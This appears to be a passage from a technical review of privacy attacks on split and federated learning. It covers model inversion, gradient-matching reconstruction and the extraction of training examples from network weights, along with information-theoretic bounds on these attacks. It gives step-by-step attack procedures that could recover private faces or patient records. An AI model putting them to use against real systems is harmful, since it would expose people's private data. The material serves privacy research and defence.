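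The count also treats every number as new information. A colour image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2,352 values, so nothing computed from it can reveal more than those values. Yet for a client with 50 tissue images, the count for federated learning is 4,705 numbers per image. If the count is capped at 2,352, cutting the network reduces it by at most 48 numbers per image, or 2%. For the CT scans the cut gives no reduction, because the activations are almost three times as large as the image. Only the cuts for hospital records compress the data much. The Vanderbilt network turns 2,808 values into 64.

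Some records can also be exposed even when average recovery is low. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack on gradients recovered only a small share of the images in some batches, but it recovered those images exactly.

The table also shows a conflict between two of split learning's selling points, less computation for the client and protection against inversion. In the image networks, the client does 77% less computation than in federated learning because it runs only two convolutional layers and a pooling step, but these barely compress the image. In the eICU network, the cut is narrow, but the client holds all but 2,081 of the parameters. The ResNet-50 example has the same problem, since a cut that late leaves the server little more than the final classification layer.

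Li and colleagues call their count "by no means a rigorous measure of data privacy", and they did not run an inversion attack against either method. Their experiments therefore support the claims about accuracy and computing resources, but only their argument supports the claim about inversion.

### What hidden weights protect

Hidden weights do protect the data in one way, by making the activations ambiguous. Suppose the client part multiplies each of two measurements by a separate weight, and the server receives (4, 3). If the weights are 2 and 1, the input was (2, 3). If they are 1 and 3, the input was (4, 1). Any other pair of non-zero weights gives another input that fits just as well, so the server cannot work out the right input from this one message, however much computation it uses.

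But the client applies the same weights to every record, so the server can learn about the weights from the records as a group. Suppose the server knows from public health statistics that the first measurement averages 2.5 and the second 2. If the activations average 5 and 2 over several thousand patients, the weights are probably 2 and 1. The server can then decode every message it has stored, including (4, 3).

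A real client part mixes its inputs and has far more weights, so averages would not be enough. The server can instead use auxiliary data to train a substitute for the client part until the substitute's outputs are distributed like the activations the clients send. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes an attack by a server that follows the protocol and does not know the structure of the client part. The server's only outside knowledge is a dataset from the same domain as the private data, usually with a somewhat different distribution. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, assume instead that the server knows the architecture of the client part but has no auxiliary data. Both attacks recover inputs, but their success depends heavily on the network and the data, as the experiments with honest servers show.

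Sometimes the server does not need to infer the weights. Developers often build on a network that someone else trained and published. If the client part keeps the published weights, anyone can download it. If training adjusts them, the published version may still be a close guess. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2022) lists three more situations in which the attacker has the client part: the server supplied the model, the server averages the clients' parts, or a client colludes with the server.

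The usual protocols are particularly vulnerable to collusion because the clients share the same weights, either passing them on in turn or averaging them as in SplitFed. A single client that gives these weights to the server therefore exposes all the others. A server operator who can enrol a client of its own does not need an accomplice. Once the server has the weights, it can run auxiliary images through the client part, collect the activations, and train a decoder, a network that turns activations back into images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that collusion would greatly weaken the protection of the other clients' data.

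Clients could stop sharing the weights of their parts of the network. In *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing To Enhance Client-side Data Privacy*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2022) had each client keep its own layers and found that this reduced leakage by up to 50%. Sharing weights therefore makes inversion easier, but even in the best case about half of the leakage remained. Keeping the weights private also makes training harder, because the server's layers tend to lose what they learned from earlier clients. Pham and colleagues reduced this problem by caching.

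### The objection that splitting is only obscurity

Pasquini and colleagues argue that splitting a network achieves little more than "security through obscurity", protection that lasts only while attackers do not know how the system works. A neural network is a smooth, differentiable function, which makes it naturally easy to invert, and dividing it between two computers does not change that. They add that the server directs the training of the client's layers through the gradient it returns, so a dishonest server can steer those layers towards a form it can invert.

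Relying on the secrecy of the client part's weights is security through obscurity, while relying on a secret encryption key is not, because the weights make a poor key. A good key is random, but the weights come out of a training process that the server influences. The owner of a key can replace it at any time, whereas clients can replace the weights only by retraining. Encrypted messages reveal practically nothing about the key, but every message from the client part contains some evidence about its weights. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) notes that schemes built on a secret encoder can fail once an attacker has seen enough inputs together with their encodings. It therefore assumes that the attacker knows everything about the client part except the random noise it adds.

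The experiment by Pham and colleagues suggests that secrecy can still make an attack harder. But the stronger reply to Pasquini and colleagues is that part of the case for splitting does not depend on secrecy. If the client part destroys information about the input, an attacker who learns every weight still cannot recover that information. This argument therefore depends on whether the layers before the cut destroy enough of it.

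### Why depth need not destroy anything

The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the average number of bits by which seeing *Z* reduces one's uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be the input and *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on the activations of successive layers. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so anyone who has *Z*₁ can compute *Z*₂ and must have at least as much information about the input. Hence

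*I*(*X*; *Z*₁) ≥ *I*(*X*; *Z*₂) ≥ *I*(*X*; *Z*₃) ≥ …

This is the data-processing inequality, the rigorous part of the claim that deeper activations carry less information. But it allows all these quantities to be equal. For example, a stack of a hundred layers that each double their input loses no information.

A ReLU layer can preserve all the information in its input, even though ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. To do this, the layer can use two units for each input number, one that computes *x* and one that computes −*x*. It then turns 3 into (3, 0) and −3 into (0, 3), and subtracting the second number from the first recovers the input. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that a ReLU layer needs at least two outputs per input number to give distinct inputs distinct outputs.

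A layer with random weights needs more units to give every input a different output. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) studies layers with independent, normally distributed weights and no biases. As these layers grow, the probability that all inputs have different outputs tends to one if the ratio of output units to input units is above a threshold, and to zero if the ratio is below it. Xie proved that the threshold is at least 4 and less than 7, and numerical evaluations put it near 6.7.

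That threshold covers the worst possible input, but an attacker can usually succeed below it. About half of the units fire on any given input. Each unit that fires gives the attacker, who knows the weights, one linear equation in the unknown input values. With slightly more than two outputs per input value, a typical input therefore produces enough equations to determine it exactly.

Image networks often begin by expanding the data in this way. The first convolution in Li and colleagues' CT network turns 784 values into 10,816, although its filters reuse the same weights across the image, whereas Xie studied independent weights. (The section on language models covers a related proven result.) An exact inverse may also be of little practical use. If a layer shrinks some feature of the input almost to nothing, a tiny rounding error in the activations becomes a large error in the reconstruction.

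A classifier must discard most of the information in its input by the time it outputs a label. A network that outputs only one of ten labels reveals at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits about a photograph. Li and colleagues cite the information bottleneck theory, according to which deeper layers hold more information about the label and less about the input. The data-processing inequality does not determine which layers lose the information, or whether the loss is gradual.

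Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, argue that protection can increase abruptly as the cut moves deeper. They distinguish layers that describe features of an image from later ones whose activations cluster tightly by class, and expect most of the protection to come from the transition between them. Some networks reach that transition late or not at all, so a developer cannot assume that moving the cut a few layers deeper will help. Many modern designs use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so keep each step close to invertible. In one vision transformer, a type of image network, Liu and colleagues reconstructed images accurately even from the final layer. Their theory gives a lower limit on the remaining uncertainty about the input, but they found it hard to estimate in full,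 so they use the spread of activations within each class as a practical guide.

### How lost information limits an attack

If the activations do leave some uncertainty, it sets a minimum on the error of any reconstruction. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, consider an attacker who has the client part and full knowledge of the distribution of the data. To minimise the squared error, this attacker should guess the average of all the inputs that could have produced the activations, weighted by their probability. The error is then the variance that remains. For a given variance, the normal distribution has the largest entropy, so a given amount of entropy requires at least a certain variance. For an input with *d* values, the mean squared error is at least

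exp(2*H*(*x*|*z*)/*d*) / (2π*e*)

where *H*(*x*|*z*) is the entropy of the input given the activations. For example, if each pixel is still uncertain by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.1, the formula gives 0.01, which is exactly the variance.

The entropy here is defined for continuous quantities and falls to minus infinity as a quantity becomes exactly known, so the bound is zero if the client part is invertible and adds no noise. To get a computable estimate, Xia and colleagues add normally distributed noise to the activations and approximate their distribution with a mixture of normal distributions. Computing this estimate involves dividing by the size of the noise, so the guarantee disappears as the noise goes to zero.

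In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) also add noise for this reason, but they define leakage by how little the attacker's guess varies for a given input. This has the odd result that an attacker who ignored the activations and always guessed the same picture would count as causing unlimited leakage.

The same kind of reasoning works for shared parameters. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) derives a minimum error for an attacker reconstructing a training record when the model is trained with DP-SGD, a standard method that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. The attacker sees the parameters after every step, has all the other training records, and knows the missing record's distribution. The minimum depends on how varied the data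 are and on how many bits the training reveals about the record. In the main term of the bound, each additional bit per value halves the minimum typical error.

Their limit on the number of bits depends only on the amount of noise and how often training samples each record, not on the architecture or the number of parameters. Li and colleagues' assumption that a larger network reveals more in proportion to its size therefore does not hold for this kind of training. On four image collections, Bourne and Allison's bounds ruled out perfect reconstruction even at settings that practitioners regard as weak privacy (ε above 10). Federated learning can thus have a guarantee against inversion without cutting the network, provided training adds noise.

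Noise is harder to use at the cut than in shared updates. An update combines many records, so noise can hide one record while leaving the overall trend visible. The activations for one patient depend on that patient alone, and the server needs them to make a prediction. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) cites a proof by Carlini and colleagues that no encoding of single records can be useful while making any two records nearly indistinguishable, as strong differential privacy would require. Researchers working on the cut have therefore settled for the weaker goal of guaranteeing a minimum error for anyone trying to reconstruct the input.

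### The Fisher-information bound

Maeng and colleagues obtain such a minimum from Fisher information, which measures how sensitively the probability of a message depends on the input. Take a single measurement *x*, and suppose the client sends *z* = *f*(*x*) + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The derivative of the log-probability of *z* with respect to *x* is

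*s* = *f*′(*x*)(*z* − *f*(*x*)) / σ²

The average of *s* is zero, and the average of *s*² is the Fisher information, *I* = *f*′(*x*)²/σ².

Now suppose the attacker's guess *g*(*z*) is unbiased, meaning that for every *x* its average over the noise is *x*. If *x* rises slightly, the average guess must rise by the same amount. Differentiating that average with respect to *x* gives E[*g s*] = 1, where E stands for the average over the noise. Because *s* averages zero, it follows that E[(*g* − *x*)*s*] = 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares. Therefore 1 ≤ E[(*g* − *x*)²] × *I*, and

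E[(*g* − *x*)²] ≥ 1/*I* = σ²/*f*′(*x*)²

This is the Cramér–Rao bound. If the client multiplies its measurement by 2 and adds noise with σ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.01/4 = 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. An attacker who knows the weight is 2 can achieve this minimum by halving the message.

For an input with *d* values, the derivatives form a matrix *J*, the Jacobian, and the Fisher information becomes the matrix *JᵀJ*/σ². Applying the same argument to each value and averaging gives

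mean squared error ≥ *d*σ² / Tr(*JᵀJ*)

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. With the weights 2 and 1 from the ambiguity example and σ = 0.1, the minimum is 2 × 0.01/5 = 0.004. This calculation gives the attacker the weights, so it does not depend on keeping them secret.

Real attackers are rarely unbiased. Someone who knows the population can pull every guess towards the average patient, which lowers the error when the message is noisy. Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which applies the same reasoning to the inputs and messages together:

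mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average Fisher information per value + prior information per value)

The prior information measures how tightly the population constrains the input. For a measurement that varies normally with standard deviation 0.1, the prior information is 1/0.1² = 100. The message above, with a weight of 2 and σ = 0.1, has Fisher information 400, so no attack can have an average error below 1/(100 + 400) = 0.002. With ten times as much noise, the Fisher information falls to 4 and the minimum rises to about 0.0096. Guessing the average without the message gives 0.01, so a message this noisy hardly helps the attacker.

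Without noise, σ is zero, the Fisher information is infinite, and the lower bound on the error is zero. The inequality therefore guarantees no protection for ordinary split learning, where the client part always gives the same output for the same input, although an attack may still fail. To use the bound, Maeng and colleagues had to add noise at the cut and replace ReLU and max pooling with smoother functions.

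The noise reduces accuracy, especially when the cut is early. Maeng and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an image network that classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without noise. They added enough noise to give the same Fisher information per value at each cut. Accuracy fell to 10.7% with a cut after the first convolution, which is about chance for ten classes, and to 78.5% with a late cut. Adding a layer that compressed the activations and training the network to tolerate noise raised these figures to 74.4% and 92.4%.

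Even with noise, the bound is an average over the population, so some records may be easier to reconstruct than it suggests. It also requires an estimate of the prior information, and a poor estimate can make the bound wrong. When Maeng and colleagues added only slight smoothing noise to CIFAR-10 images, one attack had a lower reconstruction error than their estimated minimum.

### A guarantee without noise

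Hwang and colleagues published a bound in August 2026 that can work without noise. They first improved the bound for the noisy case. The earlier bound adds up the sensitivity in all directions before inverting it, so one very sensitive direction can make the bound low even if the others are well protected. Inverting each direction's sensitivity separately and then averaging gives a higher minimum error. For the weights 2 and 1 with σ = 0.1 and no prior knowledge, the minimum rises from 0.004 to (0.0025 + 0.01)/2 = 0.00625, which is the error of the best unbiased attack.

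Their noise-free bound depends on whether the input can change in some direction without changing the client part's output. If the client sends only the sum of two measurements, the inputs (2, 3) and (4, 1), which were hard to tell apart earlier because the weights were hidden, both give 5. Learning the weights no longer helps, because the client never sends the difference between the measurements. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, the bound is half that variance, which is half the error of guessing without any message.

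The bound is above zero only if the client part ignores the same direction for every input. If it ignores one direction for some images and another for the rest, as layers with ReLU often do, the average sensitivity can be positive in every direction, which makes the bound zero even though each image has lost some information.

Exact zeros are also rare in trained networks, so in testing, Hwang and colleagues counted a direction as ignored if its average squared sensitivity was below one ten-thousandth of the largest. No attack they tried broke the resulting bounds, but their proof covers only directions that the client part ignores completely. Without noise, an attacker with precise enough activations could amplify the directions that it almost ignores. The bounds were loosest for deep, trained client parts, where the attacks did much worse than the bounds allowed. Hwang and colleagues leave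 open whether depth gives protection not reflected in the bounds or better attacks would succeed.

This result distinguishes between the networks that Li and colleagues' count treated alike. The cut in their CT network is wider than the image, so its width does not force the client part to lose any information. In the Vanderbilt network, by contrast, the client part is a single fully connected layer that reduces 2,808 values to 64, so changing a record along any of at least 2,744 independent directions leaves the output unchanged. These directions are the same for every patient. If the records vary smoothly enough to meet the theorem's conditions, any attacker's average reconstruction error from one message must be above zero, even if the attacker has all the weights.

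During training, however, the server receives more than one message about each patient. Over the 50 passes that Li and colleagues ran, every record produces 50 × 64 = 3,200 numbers, more than the 2,808 values it contains. The weights change between passes, so the layer may ignore slightly different directions each time. An attacker who obtained the weights for every pass, for example from a colluding client, could try to combine the messages, and a bound for a single message does not show that this would fail.

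## Experiments on finished models

Anyone who obtains a network trained by federated learning can attack it without having seen any training updates. Most such attacks recover what a class of records looks like. Some newer ones recover individual training records, but so far only from small networks.

### From drug doses to faces

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion with an attack on a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The formula is a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose from age, height, other medicines and the variants of two genes. The attacker can run the model, knows the patient's actual dose and some or all of the other inputs, and tries to infer a gene variant.

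Suppose the model predicts 40 mg a week if this patient has the first variant, 30 mg with the second and 20 mg with the third, and the patient takes 22 mg. The third variant fits best, but the attack also accounts for how common each variant is. It multiplies each variant's frequency by the probability that the model would be wrong by the observed amount, and picks the variant with the largest product. If other entries are missing, it first adds up the products for each variant over all possible values of those entries.

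Given the rest of a patient's record, the attack identified the correct variant of one gene, VKORC1, for about 58% of the 2,644 training patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For the other gene, it did no better than guessing. On 853 patients outside the training set, accuracy for VKORC1 was only about three percentage points lower. Most of the leak therefore came from the gene's effect on the dose, and leaving a patient out of the training set would have done little to protect them.

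Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, found a leak that depended much more on whether a person was in the training data. They attacked decision trees published on BigML, a machine-learning service that also listed how many training records had followed each path through a tree. These counts let them infer sensitive survey answers, such as whether a respondent had admitted to infidelity, with no false positives on two trees. The attack was much less precise for people outside the training data.

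The same paper extended inversion to face recognition. An attacker cannot try every possible picture of 10,304 pixels, so the attack uses gradient descent to adjust the pixels until the network is as confident as possible that the picture shows a chosen person. Online workers then used the resulting image to pick that person out of a line-up. For the simplest network, they were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers were right nearly 95% of the time. Two networks with hidden layers gave worse images, though workers still did far better than chance.

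The main objection to this search is that it recovers a class average, which reveals little unless the members of the class look alike. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) reports running the search on a network trained to separate 500 small photographs into animals and vehicles. The resulting images were blurry and mostly resembled one another, whatever the starting point. The objection is weaker for face recognition, where a recognisable likeness is a leak even if it matches no photograph in the training set.

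### Searching among realistic faces

Adjusting pixels directly works badly on deep networks, because many unrealistic images also produce high confidence. Jia and colleagues, in *The Secret Revealer* (2020), therefore restricted the search to realistic images. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. The attacker trains it on public data and then looks for the code *z* that minimises

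*L*(*T*(*G*(*z*)), *c*) + γ*R*(*z*)

where *G* is the generator, *T* is the network under attack and *c* is the chosen person. The first term is small when *T* is confident that the picture shows *c*, and the second when the picture is realistic. The constant γ sets the balance between them.

Plug and Play Attacks (Struppek and colleagues, 2022) use a ready-made generator for high-resolution faces. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Confidently Wrong*. The attacker first draws random codes for the generator and keeps those whose pictures the attacked model already matches to the chosen person with some confidence. The attacker then improves these codes by gradient descent, randomly transforming the pictures so that the match does not depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Finally, the attacker keeps the pictures that still match best after further random changes.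 In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the second stage takes only 50 steps, and the generator is trained on faces of people who do not appear in the private data.

Later attacks make the result depend less on the public faces. IF-GMI (2024) also adjusts the generator's intermediate layers, and PPDG (2024) retrains the generator during the attack to bring it closer to the private data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still treats these two and Plug and Play as the state of the art for high-resolution images.

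Researchers usually score these attacks with a second classifier trained on the same private data. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this classifier assigns to the intended person. By this measure the attacks are very successful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests in November 2026, PPDG reached 96% accuracy against an undefended network trained on 530 people, and 78% against the more vulnerable of two networks trained on 1,000 people.

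In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed that this score can be badly inflated. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 model each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target, and asked whether it showed the same person. On real photographs, Gemini's answer was yes for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones. The table shows some of the 27 set-ups they rescored. LOMMA is an attack that uses extra models to avoid overfitting to the target network.

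| Attack | Private faces and target network | Generator's training data | Accepted by the classifier | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | FFHQ (public photographs) | 91% | 28% |
| Plug and Play | FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | FFHQ | 87% | 30% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | MetFaces (faces in artworks) | 73% | 2% |
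| LOMMA | CelebA, VGG16 | CelebA | 90% | 80% |
| LOMMA | CelebA, VGG16 | FFHQ | 63% | 55% |

In the first row, the classifier accepted 95% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted, but 90% of those that Gemini rejected. It accepted under 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers labelled with random names. The search seems to find patterns that make the target network confident but don't look like the person, and a second network trained on the same faces responds to the same patterns.

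Zhang and colleagues also scored their attacks with a classifier. They reported 86% for Plug and Play against ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, almost the same as the 87% in the second row, so the share of recognisable faces may also have been nearer 30%. That is still well above the 4% for strangers. The table also shows that an attacker gains a lot from auxiliary data close to the private data, since LOMMA did far better with a generator trained on CelebA, the collection that the private faces came from.

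### Solving for the training examples

Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable copies of particular training images using only the trained weights and the range of possible pixel values. Their attack relies on how training determines the final weights.

Suppose a classifier computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The training set has two examples of class +1, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one of class −1, (−1, −1). After the classifier gets all three right, training keeps enlarging the weights, because more extreme scores reduce the loss further. The ratio between the weights settles at the value that puts the closest example as far from the boundary as possible. Here that means equal weights, such as (1, 1). The first two examples then score 1 and lie on the margin, meaning that no example is closer to the boundary.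 The third scores −2 and doesn't affect the final ratio. The weights (1, 1) are the sum of the two margin examples.

A theorem that Haim and colleagues take from earlier work extends this to deeper networks. As training continues, the parameters θ approach, up to an overall scale, a solution of

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ *y*ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; *x*ᵢ)

where Φ is the network's score, ∇Φ is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and *y*ᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero for examples off the margin. In the small example, the gradient of the score is simply the example itself. The theorem covers ReLU networks without residual connections and with biases only in the first layer. It assumes infinitely small steps and endless training.

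The attacker has θ and solves for everything else:

1. Create at least twice as many candidate images as the training set could contain, fill them with random noise, and label half of them +1 and half −1. Give each a random coefficient.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the equation from the candidates, and measure its squared distance from the real weights.
3. Adjust the candidates and coefficients by gradient descent to shrink that distance, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the possible range.
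4. Repeat with other settings and pool the results.

Haim and colleagues trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one to classify 500 CIFAR-10 photographs as animals or vehicles and the other to classify 500 MNIST digits as odd or even. For the photographs, the equation gives about 4.1 million conditions, one per parameter, on 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The attack recovered dozens of images from each network, noisy but clearly recognisable. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, with 40 good reconstructions out of 500, meaning an SSIM above 0.4. Almost all of these images lay on or near the margin, so the attack exposes the examples that are hardest for the network to classify.

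These counts make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. A hundred runs with 1,000 candidates each produced 100,000 images, many of them noise, and the researchers found the good ones by comparing them with the training set. A real attacker could not do that, and would have no equivalent of the label test that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use to confirm examples recovered from a gradient. The training was also unusual, because the networks went through their 500 images a million times and the first layer's weights started close to zero. The reconstructions were much worse with ordinary starting weights.

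Buzaglo and colleagues removed several of these restrictions:

- **More classes.** A network trained on 500 images in ten classes yielded 101 good reconstructions, probably because more examples lie near a boundary when there are more classes. This network classified only 32% of new images correctly.
- **Weight decay.** This common technique penalises large weights during training. When training settles, the penalty balances the loss, which makes the weights a sum of gradients without any need for the theorem. The attack then worked from ordinary starting weights, on networks that predict a number instead of a class, and on a small convolutional network.
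- **More data.** They recovered some images from a network trained on 5,000, with hidden layers of 10,000 units. Quality was lower. In general, the attack recovered more when the network was wide relative to the number of examples.

A 2024 extension attacked networks built on top of a published model, which is closer to how developers work. But *ImpMIA* (2025) describes all these attacks as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks. In a test with 100 examples, *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) again finds better reconstructions from wider networks.

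### Other data that fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search found real images, since nothing guarantees that the equation has only one solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that it has infinitely many solutions and gave two ways to construct them.

With weights of (1, 1), for example, the attacker could merge the two margin examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), into (0.5, 0.5) with a coefficient of 2, because 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1). The attacker could also split (1, 0) into (11, −10) and (−9, 10), each with a coefficient of 0.5. Multiplied by their coefficients, these add up to (1, 0), and both still score exactly 1. Both invented data sets satisfy the equation, as the real one does, so the attacker cannot use it to tell which is real. In a ReLU network, merging and splitting also require the old and new examples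 to activate the same units.

Refael and colleagues proved that for two-layer networks the invented examples can be arbitrarily far from all the real ones if the training data leave some direction unused, for instance when one pixel is black in every image. This distance can overstate the ambiguity, because if the invented images differ from the real ones only in that pixel, a viewer would still recognise the rest. Merging hides more because it blends two records into one.

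An attacker who knows that every value lies between −1 and 1 can reject the candidate (11, −10) but not (0.5, 0.5). To measure how much such knowledge matters, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the attacker's guesses at various distances from the origin. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, but the recovered points were further from the real ones when the guesses started at the wrong distance. They also attacked the CIFAR-10 network after shifting all its training pixels by a constant that the attacker did not know. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague features of a few images, and many looked like blends of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

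This does not undermine the 2022 results for ordinary photographs, because everyone knows the range of pixel values. The reply is stronger for data whose scale is not public. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but concede that an attacker might infer the amount from the network. The secret would also be hard to keep in federated learning, since every client would need it to train or use the network.

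Haim and colleagues found that long training improved reconstructions in attacks that used the pixel range. Refael and colleagues conclude from a proof that, when the attacker doesn't have that range, long training makes the attack less reliable because the invented examples can lie further from the real ones.

### What withholding weights changes

After split learning, no single party has to hold the whole finished network. Which attacks this prevents depends on whether an outsider can still submit inputs and read the predictions.

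| Attack | Weights hidden, queries allowed | First layers hidden, no queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing (2014) | Works (tested) | Attacker cannot compute a prediction (inferred) |
| Search over pixels (2015) | Works with exact confidences, much worse with rounded ones (tested) | Gradient cannot reach the pixels (inferred) |
| Search through a generator | Plug and Play does not apply, but query-only attacks exist (tested) | Gradient cannot reach the generator (inferred) |
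| Solving for training examples | May work if the attacker first copies the network through queries (proposed, untested) | At best recovers activations at the cut (inferred) |

Hiding weights thus gives little protection to a network that answers queries. Ho and colleagues cite one generative attack that uses only the network's outputs and another that needs only the predicted label. Haim and colleagues suggest the combination in the last row, noting that researchers have sometimes extracted a network's exact parameters through queries. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reconstructs training data from queries alone, but for kernel methods, which are simpler than deep networks.

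The last column shows the position of a split-learning server that cannot query the client part. The equation that Haim and colleagues solve still holds for each of the server's own parameters, but the training records enter it only through the activations at the cut. Solving it would give the server activations that the clients had already sent during training. To recover the records themselves, the server would also need a substitute for the client part, which it can try to train as the previous section described. None of the experiments on finished models tested solving the equation together with such a substitute.

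Clients, and the fed server in SplitFed, hold the first layers instead. Haim and colleagues looked for training images directly in the first layer's weights and found that at most three or four of the 1,000 units resembled one, while their full attack recovered dozens. A better attack on the first layer might recover more, because the equation implies that each unit's weights there are a mixture of the margin examples on which it fires. Dimitrov and colleagues exploited the same structure in gradients, but their method has not been tested on this problem. Since real training only comes close to satisfying the equation, the weights may not be exact enough for the method to separate the examples.

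## Experiments on shared updates

A federated server has each client's updates and the parameters from which the client computed them, which someone attacking only a finished model lacks. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, so the server cannot calculate the images directly from the gradient. Researchers usually use gradient matching instead, adjusting guessed images until they would produce the client's update.

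### How gradient matching works

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm that most of these attacks share. The server has the network's parameters and a gradient *g* that a client computed on a private batch.

1. Infer the labels *ŷ* from *g*.
2. Create as many guessed images *x̂* as the batch contains, and fill them with random noise.
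3. Run the guesses through the network and compute their gradient, ∇*L*(*x̂*, *ŷ*).
4. Compute *f* = *D*(*g*, ∇*L*(*x̂*, *ŷ*)) + λω(*x̂*). Here *D* measures how far apart the two gradients are, ω penalises unrealistic images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.
5. Work out how *f* changes with each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers *f*.
6. Go back to step 3. After a fixed number of repetitions (24,000 in the tests by Guo and colleagues), output the guesses.

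The patient in the first section had measurements of 0.6 and 0.8. If the server starts from the guess (0.5, 0.5), the squared differences between the guess's nine gradient entries and the observed ones add up to 0.083. At (0.55, 0.65), halfway to the real measurements, the total is 0.019, and at (0.6, 0.8) it is zero. The server never sees the measurements, but it can approach them by adjusting its guess to reduce the total. When the input has thousands of pixels and the network has many layers, the search can stop at a wrong answer whose gradient nearly matches the observed one.

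*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), or DLG, introduced the method. It used the squared distance between gradients, with no penalty, and adjusted the labels together with the images. It recovered images almost exactly from untrained networks, but only in batches of up to eight and at resolutions up to 64 × 64 pixels.

Searching for images and labels at the same time often fails, but iDLG (2020) showed that for a single image the server can calculate the label first. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is *p* − 1 for the correct class and *p* for every other class, where *p* is the network's probability for that class. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the derivatives are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. These are also the gradient entries for the last layer's biases, so the label is the class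 with the only negative entry.

In a batch these entries add up, but the server can still count the labels. The number of examples in a class equals the sum of the probabilities the network gave that class, minus the sum of the class's bias gradients. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. Over a batch of 20, the probabilities for "cat" sum to about 2. If the bias gradients for "cat" sum to −3, the batch contains about five cats. The server has to estimate the probabilities, which is harder once the network has learned to tell the classes apart. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes a later method that also works on trained networks.

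*Inverting Gradients* (2020) used cosine similarity to compare only the directions of the two gradients. It also penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is high in noisy images. It reconstructed single photographs at full resolution from trained networks, and recovered a few recognisable images from a batch of 100 small ones.

GradInversion (2021) returned to the squared distance but added several penalties. One uses batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations by their average and spread over a batch. The network stores typical values of both, and the penalty pushes the guesses towards images that would produce them. Another penalty pulls together the results of searches run from several random starts. GradInversion recovered recognisable photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from a pretrained ResNet-50, in batches of 8 to 48. Its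 method for finding labels works only if no class appears twice in the batch.

### The same attack under common conditions

These early papers used different networks and images, so their results are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran the Inverting Gradients attack under consistent conditions, mostly on ResNet-18, with 64 images from each collection. Reconstructions got worse with larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and more training. Depth had a particularly strong effect. A single image reconstructed from a ResNet-50 came out worse than a batch of 64 from a ResNet-18.

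Repeated labels also made the reconstructions much worse. For batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the PSNR was 22.03 when all the labels differed and 14.03 when they were all the same, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 8% of the full range to 20%. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, so the server has trouble separating them. The same explanation fits the effect of training, because the gradients of different images are more alike in a trained network than in an untrained one.

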